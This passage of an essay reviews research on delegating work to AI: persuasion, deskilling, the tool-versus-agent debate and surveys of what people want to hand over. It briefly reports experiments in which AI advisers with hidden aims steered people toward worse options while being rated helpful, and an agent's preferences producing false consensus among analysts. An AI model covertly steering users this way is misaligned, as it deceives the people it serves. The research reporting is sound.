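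Other research gives reason to doubt that persuasion is harmless. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message lengths. An analyst may therefore find an agent convincing partly because it has given her more information than she can check.

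People can also be satisfied with an adviser that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and others in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional problems before and after consulting an AI. The AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76 and 87 per cent of the people they advised called them helpful. Unlike Anthropic's analysts, these people came to favour options that were worse for them, but people's own impressions did not reveal what had happened in either study.

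If the board hired its analyst for an independent opinion, it hardly matters to the board whether she deferred to the agent or was persuaded by it. Suppose the board hires two analysts, and both use an agent with the same preferences. If each analyst would be equally likely to choose either option without the agent, but follows it 86 per cent of the time, the two will agree on any one decision about 76 per cent of the time instead of 50. They will agree on all four decisions about a third of the time instead of one time in 16. The board would think two experts had confirmed each other, when much of their agreement came from one model. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

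### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work, and advise organisations to settle which decisions need a person's own judgement and allow time for them.

In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so there is some reason to ask analysts for their view first. But the 38 cases in which analysts spoke first suggest that this wouldn't be enough. If an agent disagrees with half of its users, and people switch as often as they did in those cases, 60 per cent of the users it opposes and 94 per cent of those it supports will end up agreeing with it. That is 77 per cent of all users, down from 86 per cent. This rough estimate may be optimistic,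 because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who give one only when asked.

Buçinca's forcing designs and Palod's two-sided arguments both made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers, but both were tested on tasks with right answers. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a judgement call, where success would mean that people with different priorities made different choices.

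Arguing both sides seems the more promising of the two, since the agent's influence came from arguing for only one option. It could still fail if the agent wrote a stronger argument for the side it preferred, or put that side first. An experimenter could test this by repeating the coin flips with an agent that argues both sides and measuring how close agreement comes to 50 per cent.

Turner proposes giving an agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to say how different choices might change its conclusions. In the cooperative's case, four decisions with two options each give only 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent could run them all in minutes. If 15 showed a gain above 4 per cent, the analyst's preferences would barely matter. If only eight did,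 she could show the board which decision made the difference.

Showing the versions side by side would also let the board choose a measure itself and see the result, much as the tenant does with her slider. Whether to count yield per hectare or per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative's members want from their farms, and an analyst has no special authority to decide that for them. The method works only for decisions that somebody has noticed, though, and an agent won't list one it made silently.

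An ordinary review is unlikely to catch such a decision, because it contains no error. KIberblick recommends noting one's own inclination before writing the prompt, then recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones a person examined. This takes a minute or two and gives a later reader better evidence of independent judgement than a signature does.

### Ceding judgement in everyday use

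Outside experiments, researchers have to look through records of conversations for signs that users have lost influence over the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", which includes cases where a user seems to hand over a judgement that depends on their own values. In some, the chatbot gave definitive moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send unchanged.

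Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which could still be many people on a service of this size. The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over the period studied. But the researchers judged only potential, based on the text, and didn't know what users did next or whether they regretted it. Some people who ask for a script already know what they want to say and need help only with the wording.

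We can also learn little from the low rate about the milder influence in the coin-flip study. An analyst who accepts a reasonable suggestion about how to weight farms wouldn't look disempowered in a transcript or describe herself that way.

Records of work with agents have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. This division is often sensible, but choosing a statistical method looks like a decision about how to do an analysis, and for the cooperative it could determine whether the advisory service survived.

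Users' ratings won't correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a developer who trains a model to earn approval could teach it to take over more of its users' judgement.

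## Do users gain skill or lose it?

A tenant who uses the lease program for ten years may get better at using the program, at reading leases, or both. She might learn to work on one clause at a time and to check anything about deposits against the original, yet still struggle to understand a paper lease without the program. The two kinds of learning can conflict, because the easiest way to get good results from the program may be to let it do the work that would have taught her to read leases.

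### Learning the tool

People learn a control by using it and watching what happens. The effect has to come quickly enough for them to connect it with what they did, and the same action has to do roughly the same thing each time. Undo helps because users can easily reverse an experiment that fails. For practice to keep helping, the tool must also have more to learn. Anyone can fully learn a one-button photo filter in a minute, whereas Bryan, after hundreds of hours with his sound editor, outperformed almost every newcomer.

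Language models are harder to learn because they can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a button marked "simpler" lowers a clause's reading level by half a school grade on average, but the level of each rewrite also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of one grade. If the tenant makes one version with the button and one without it, the first will be simpler only about 64 per cent of the time, so she could reasonably conclude that the button does nothing. If the developer cuts the standard deviation to a fifth of a grade, the figure rises to 96 per cent, and she can learn what the button does after one or two presses.

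When a new model replaces the old one, a phrase that reliably produced short answers in March may stop working in April, and the tenant can't tell which of her other habits are out of date. Some of what she loses, though, is knowledge of faults that no longer exist. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. If better models caused the fall, people who had become good at fixing broken code in these sessions had less use for that skill by April.

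### What experts get from an agent

The same analysis also compares users by expertise, which a model rated on a five-point scale using transcripts from some 235,000 people. The ratings apply to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce.

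A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These success and failure rates control for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation.

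Most of the advantage came from having a working grasp of the subject. Going from intermediate to expert added much less.

One reason for caution is that the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and the analysis compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this is a general limit of usage data, which can show people using abilities they already have but not whether they are forming new ones.

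That limit matters because the useful ability was largely knowledge of the task. Today's experts gained that knowledge mostly by doing the work themselves, and agents now do some of that work for their successors.

### The practice that automation removes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in industrial plants and aircraft can lose skill when they stop controlling a process by hand and watch a computer do it instead. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments. After months of watching, she may overshoot, correct too far, and have to wait to see what each change does. But she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

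The operator's understanding of the process has the same weakness, because people build this knowledge by using it and finding out whether it worked. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Mitchell and colleagues raise a modern version of this concern about people who approve agents' actions.

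Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers rejected that idea. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in. She also wrote that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when another way would be more efficient.

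Her paper explains why skill should fade but doesn't measure how fast. Most recent experiments with AI don't either. They test whether people who are still learning acquire a skill, which is easier to study in an afternoon.

### Learners who lose their assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils studying mathematics. According to KQED, the researchers randomly assigned each classroom to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. Teachers reviewed a lesson before the pupils practised. Pupils with the plain chatbot got practice grades 48 per cent higher than those with no AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version got grades 127 per cent higher. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored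 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in the hint-giving version largely prevented this loss.

Most pupils with the plain chatbot simply asked for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The tutor chatbot had the correct solutions, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy.

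*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a later set of experiments. Wrong answers from the AI can't explain it, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem. Adults recruited online worked through fraction problems with or without the AI, then tried three more alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these three problems, and the others solved 74 per cent. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI. After they corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

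In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. They also skipped more problems (13 per cent compared with 5 per cent), although the two groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers made people less willing to persist. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so lost practice or patience is a more likely cause of the lower scores than lost skill. Participants also had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

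Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent (Techzine: *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*). The assistant group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their exchanges with the assistant.

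Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
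| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the 86 per cent figure is unreliable. The broader split is more believable. People who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well as those without it, while people who used it to avoid that effort did much worse. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

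The programmers without AI may have learned partly from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user, and many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging questions, which is unfortunate because finding faults is much of the work left to a programmer when AI writes the code.

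### Students who learned more with AI

The results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Part of this gain of 0.28 standard deviations may come from rule-breaking during the test, which was more common in the AI group. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, and the AI group also wrote somewhat better essays unaided. Neither of these later differences quite reached statistical significance.

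Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so their own result is not unusual. However, many of those experiments used AI designed for teaching, while theirs used ordinary ChatGPT.

Time is one possible reason these students gained when Liu's participants lost. Both of Contractor and Reyes's groups spent nearly all of the time available, and students with AI spent a little less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Liu's participants could type "answer?" and move on. The students also knew they would be tested and could win money by doing well. And they were learning facts and arguments, which a chatbot can explain, whereas Liu's participants were calculating with fractions, which takes practice.

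How students used the AI also mattered. Most asked it to explain things, but 9 per cent of AI users had it do the work. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than the students without AI. Only a handful of people were in this 9 per cent, but the programmers showed the same pattern.

Longer-term evidence is mostly correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed more signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for people linked to the teams of two elite contests. This exception may arise because contests without AI select people who use it well when practising, or because strong programmers are harmed less by using it badly.

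### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

Bainbridge was concerned with people who were already skilled, and far fewer studies have examined them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of about 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the AI.

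The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but it's hard to know what caused it. An earlier trial had found that the device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the original rate to 34 per cent. The doctors' actual rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, so something had apparently lowered detection both with and without the AI.

A loss of skill or attention could have caused the fall in detection rates, but so could a change in patients or workload. The four centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they had room for people on the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The falls were also largest at the centres with the highest original rates, as one would expect if those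 rates had been partly due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

If the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the consequences for a patient whose adenoma was missed would be the same.

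Other findings are more positive. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of similar software by Okumura and others, describes the study's results as a "reassuring signal". Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and others in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a suggestion was good. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this research and concludes that it doesn't yet establish lasting skill loss. That seems right. There is decent evidence that handing over a task can stop people from learning it, but much weaker evidence that experts forget what they knew.

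### Skills that people can afford to lose

Even a real loss of skill may not matter. Few drivers can adjust a carburettor, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn. Software engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they learn fewer programming languages, or learn them less thoroughly, and rely less on knowing the details of each library. They said they work instead on designing software and directing agents. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

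Anthropic's data also support it. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent, so knowing how to program gave surprisingly little advantage. But a program can pass its tests and still contain a fault they don't cover, and the figures don't show whether the accountant would notice such a fault.

So the argument works when a person doesn't need the skill to judge the result. Syntax mostly meets this condition, because a program with bad syntax usually won't run. Debugging doesn't, at least while people remain responsible for faults the AI misses. The argument also depends on what happens when the machine fails. Bainbridge thought that if a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically, without needing an operator to rescue it. An aircraft in flight can't stop, but a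 tenant can usually wait a day if the lease program goes offline.

In medicine, the argument would be strong if the AI were always on and patients did at least as well as before, because a doctor's unaided skill would then matter mainly when the equipment broke down. The Polish centres did not meet both conditions, since detection with the AI was, if anything, lower than before.

Losing some skills matters even when the results are fine, as in Wang's examples of cooking and music. Skills also support one another. A young lawyer who never drafts a contract may not develop the judgement to supervise a person or an AI system that does. It is hard to know in advance which dull tasks teach that judgement, and employers are tempted to assume that none do.

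### Designs that leave some work for the user

The most familiar remedy is to give hints before answers. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls the choice between helping and holding back the "assistance dilemma", an old problem in education research. Learners miss out on practice if they get too much help and get stuck if they get too little.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. Steering raised later test scores in four of them. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations for Bastani's tutor over the plain chatbot, 0.13 to 0.14 for requiring pupils to take notes, 0.22 for written guidance and 0.78 for a structured sequence of prompts. In one of the other two, a tutor built to guide learners did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance discouraged students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their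 exam results.

A system can also choose what people practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had a chatbot told to withhold answers until they had made a substantial effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm estimated each pupil's knowledge from the number of serious attempts they needed and their conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counted as a better sign of knowledge than asking for the answer. The algorithm then simulated possible sequences of problems and chose the next problem from four levels of difficulty.

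Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a paper exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to greater engagement. Both groups had the same chatbot, which withheld answers, so the experiment can't show how much withholding them contributed. But because it lasted five months and used an exam without AI, it is a much better test of learning than a quiz at the end of an hour.

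If people learn from their errors, they also need somewhere to make them. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that won't give complete solutions, and the same kind of tutor with a workbench where learners can write, run and debug code. The learners with the workbench gained most. The trial had only 54 participants, so the result needs repeating.

Designers might also make help slightly harder to get. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for the AI's help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, though some may have asked because they were already struggling. Another option is to prompt people to explain their reasoning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help in a board game gave players no reliable advantage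 when they later played alone. Players who had often reasoned aloud to the AI did better, but they too may have differed from the others from the start.

For the lease program, a designer could combine these ideas by showing a clause, asking what the reader thinks it means, and then giving the plain-language version. This would annoy a tenant who signs two leases a decade, and she would be right to switch it off. A trainee at the letting agency has more to gain from it because he will read hundreds of leases.

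Bainbridge's suggestion, regular practice without the machine, is harder to evaluate. The Polish doctors unintentionally did something close to this, carrying out nearly half of their later examinations with the AI off. If their results fell because they had lost skill, that much unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. They may also have lacked feedback on whether they were right, which Bainbridge thought people need as well as practice. A doctor who misses an adenoma seldom learns of it that day. A second doctor or the AI could review recordings of the unaided examinations and show her what she missed.

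## When is it better to hand the whole task over?

A tenant who signs two leases a decade may not want to learn how to read contracts or adjust a tool's controls. If an agent can find the unusual clauses, write to the landlord and bring back a lease she can sign, each control along the way takes more of her attention. Wang's principles help designers decide where to involve users, but people who build agents have argued since the 1990s that users would often rather be left out of the process.

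### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both positions in excerpts from two public debates. Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people point at things on a screen, each action is quick and reversible, and the result appears almost immediately. In his FilmFinder, about 1,500 films appear as dots arranged by year and popularity, and the user narrows them down by dragging sliders for length or type of film. Titles appear once few enough films remain.

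Another of Shneiderman's displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The researchers noticed some odd lines of dots and suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that police in one county had brought in all the young people they represented on the same day for possessing drugs. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern, which the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. But he cared most about responsibility, and thought people would answer for their decisions only if they could see and predict what the program did. He also thought that talk of "intelligent" agents encouraged them to blame the computer.

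Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built agents that learned a user's habits and acted on them. Her group's Kasbah system bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell her agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold out until the end of a two-month deadline. Maes argued that people would have to delegate because the web was too changeable and disorganised to display on a screen, and because ordinary users had little training and more and more to keep track of. She also argued that better controls wouldn't help with work people didn't want to do. Even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she said, she would still want someone else to do it, and she accepted never learning about cars as long as she could always call a mechanic.

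Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand an agent, bypass it and take back control. She had chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He did not object to adaptation that users don't see, as when an engine adjusts to the temperature but the car still responds predictably to the accelerator.

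Maes had also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During one debate, a man in the audience took photographs with it, and nearly all of them were unusable because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman concluded that delegating takes some knowledge too. He partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and otherwise blamed the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer.

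### Tool AI and Gwern's reply

AI safety researchers came to the same question for a different reason. They worried about what a system much more capable than people might do. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that hoped to make such a system safe by giving it the right goals. He thought this would very probably fail, and proposed "tool AI", which gives people information and lets them decide how to act on it.

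His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can change the settings or ignore it. An agent would start with the same calculation:

tool AI = work out the best action, then explain it to a person

agent = work out the best action, then carry it out

Nearly all software kept these steps separate, so Karnofsky expected that developers could leave out the execution step. He thought tool AI should be the "default picture" of how very advanced AI would work.

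He uses "tool" differently from Wang. The X-ray classifier in Agarwal's experiment was a tool AI because it took no action, though by Wang's standard it was close to an oracle.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would displace tool AI for two reasons. One is economic. People want to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A person who has to approve each action also limits how much a faster machine can help:

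largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

If a person takes half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose a letting agency's renewals take an hour each, with 50 minutes for the software and ten for a clerk's review. Removing the review would save a sixth of the time. If the software were ten times faster, a renewal would take 15 minutes with the review, and removing it would save two-thirds of the time.

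Gwern illustrates the effect on quality with advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and their choices still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. In terms of the accuracy condition, players had begun to spoil good moves more often than they fixed bad ones. People now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings.

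Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, but a system that can select more cat photographs to train on will improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict people's moves from records of their games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

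Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool AI, since it can choose not to act. Wang similarly claims that a hybrid can do no worse than full automation. Both arguments depend on an extra option being harmless, which is true only if the person or system that has it knows when to use it. Gwern states this condition himself, saying that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, which an agent that deletes the wrong files hasn't done.

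### What happened by late 2026

An online discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), compared the two forecasts eleven years after Karnofsky's essay. One contributor credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

Users have since delegated much more of their work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, its agent Codex produced 64 per cent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business users in June 2026. This figure overstates how much people delegate because it counts text, and an agent writes far more per request than a chatbot does. But the change extends beyond programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85 per cent of their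 output with Codex. Other firms may not follow as quickly, since these employees work for the company that makes Codex.

Gwern's bottleneck has appeared too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. Other companies may be changing similarly. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring.

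Agents have also made it harder to separate working out an action from carrying it out. A programming agent runs the tests, reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again. If it could only give advice, somebody would have to run every test for it, and it would learn much less per hour. Karnofsky's separation still applies to larger pieces of work, where an agent presents a plan and waits for approval.

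So Gwern made the better forecast about what people would build, but that doesn't settle whether tool AI would be safer, which was Karnofsky's main claim. Karnofsky had considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. Developers of ordinary agents have instead done something closer to what he suggested for a tool AI that collects its own data, which was to drop human review of steps once they had proved reliable. For example, Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with an automated check, which caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

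Gwern also doubts that a system is much safer when it can only give advice. The more people trust a system, the less they check its advice, and a summary can leave out the drawback that matters most. The coin-flip experiment supports him, since the agent determined most of the analysts' decisions just by giving advice.

### What people say they want

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of an AI agent, such as booking travel, managing medication or keeping a journal. The uses covered nine areas of life, and each person considered one from each area. For each use, they were asked how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

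People wanted AI to do everything in 15 per cent of answers, a lot in another 26 per cent, and little or nothing in 34 per cent. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted AI to do nothing in 32 per cent of answers.

People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did a task wanted to delegate slightly less of it. On a scale from 0 to 4, people with extreme worry wanted to delegate about 0.3 less than people with no worry, after adjusting for other factors. People with complete trust in the agent wanted to delegate about 1.9 more than people with no trust. Privacy worries made no clear difference after the same adjustment. These are correlations, and people who want to delegate a task may talk themselves into trusting the agent.

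Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Their survey offers good evidence that people want to share tasks with AI, but much weaker evidence that they want to approve its actions. When people described in their own words how the AI should do the task, about 66 per cent of those who gave usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48 per cent asked the AI to do the task or produce the result, and 26 per cent did both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Many people may have taken the final say for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly.

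The participants judged imaginary agents, and 62 per cent had a positive view of AI. They wanted to delegate more of a task if they had already used AI for it, so their preferences may change with experience.

Shao and colleagues found a similar preference for sharing work in their 2025 study of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, which Wheeler and colleagues summarise. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. That gap will probably widen as agents improve, because agents will need less human help but workers may want to be involved for other reasons.

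### What people do

Records of ordinary chat use show delegation rising and then partly falling back. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in 2025 that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. The trend had partly reversed by November, when Anthropic classed 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations as collaborative and 45 per cent as automated. Anthropic (2026) found that the collaborative share had risen slightly again by February.

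But people may have moved the tasks they wanted to delegate from chat to agents. Anthropic's June report (2026) compared how people made the same things in different products. For blog posts, the median conversation had 13 rounds in the chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work, while the median Claude Code session had a single user prompt. Claude Code's users also left more to Claude on most other kinds of output, even when the model was the same.

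Users choose their product, so some probably open Claude Code because they already want to delegate. Someone who types one prompt may also spend an hour editing the post afterwards. Still, the gap is so wide that how much people delegate probably depends on the product's design as well as on their wishes and the task. A chat window prompts the user to reply after every answer, while an agent keeps working until it has finished.

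People also seem to stay involved when the work is valuable. Work conversations in chat and Cowork had about one and a half times as many rounds when they matched tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as when they matched tasks from the worst-paid third. Claude also wrote more in each round, so its extra work didn't replace the user's.

Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 people. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. This is some evidence against the idea that delegation leaves people feeling diminished, although people who had a bad experience with it may have stopped delegating or left. The average respondent hoped for collaboration over the next decade, with AI taking over the drudgery and people keeping the meaningful work.

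The surveys and the usage records cover different people and tasks, and few people in either group want to approve everything, so it would be too simple to conclude that people ask for control and then give it away. But the figures from Anthropic's staff suggest one way that practice could drift from what people want. An employee may want the final say over her agents' work, then find that using it properly would take half her week.

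### When the process is the point

Wang thinks that asking when a machine will take over a task can distract people from asking what they would lose. In his essay for Stanford HAI, he recalls a philosopher asking him whether there would ever be robot musicians. He answered, partly joking, that there might, but only after people worked out what it would mean to have robot philosophers.

Recorded music is his best evidence that people still want to do things themselves when a good product is available. For about a century, people have been able to hear performances far better than their own at almost no cost, and they still sing, play and compose. Ready-made meals haven't stopped people cooking either.

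Better AI isn't a reason to hand over a task that someone does for enjoyment. A better song generator helps a person who mainly wants good songs. But if she writes songs because she enjoys working out the next line, the generator does that part for her, however good its songs are. Chess programs have beaten the best players for years, but people still play each other without help.

Outside hobbies, too, doing a task yourself can be part of its value. A letter of condolence matters partly because the sender took the trouble to write it, so a more eloquent one from an agent could mean less to the recipient. People who keep a journal to understand their own feelings also need to do at least some of the writing.

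Enjoyment is a reason to keep far fewer of the tasks people do for money. A letting agency's clients want correct leases and have no reason to pay extra because the clerk enjoys drafting them. If a rival produces the same leases more cheaply without a clerk, her enjoyment won't protect her job. Gwern's economic argument applies fully to her work, but barely applies to someone playing the piano at home.

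A designer also can't tell from the name of an activity whether people value doing it. Maes didn't want to repair her car, but some people spend their weekends repairing theirs. She also remarked that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have an agent suggest a film. The same person might enjoy browsing for an hour the next day. Most activities also include work that nobody would miss. A composer may want to write the melody but have a machine copy out the instrumental parts. A useful test is to ask whether she would still want to do a task if she could get a perfect result without doing it. She might still want to write the melody, but she almost certainly wouldn't want to do the copying.

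Fulfilment had a small effect in Wheeler's survey, which suggests that it isn't a major consideration for most everyday tasks. But people may overlook it until it's gone. Someone who hands over all her cooking to save time could find after a year that she misses it, and a survey about imaginary agents wouldn't detect that.

### Comparing tasks

A rough sum brings these considerations together:

benefit of delegating = effort saved − effort of instructing and checking − added risk − value of doing it oneself

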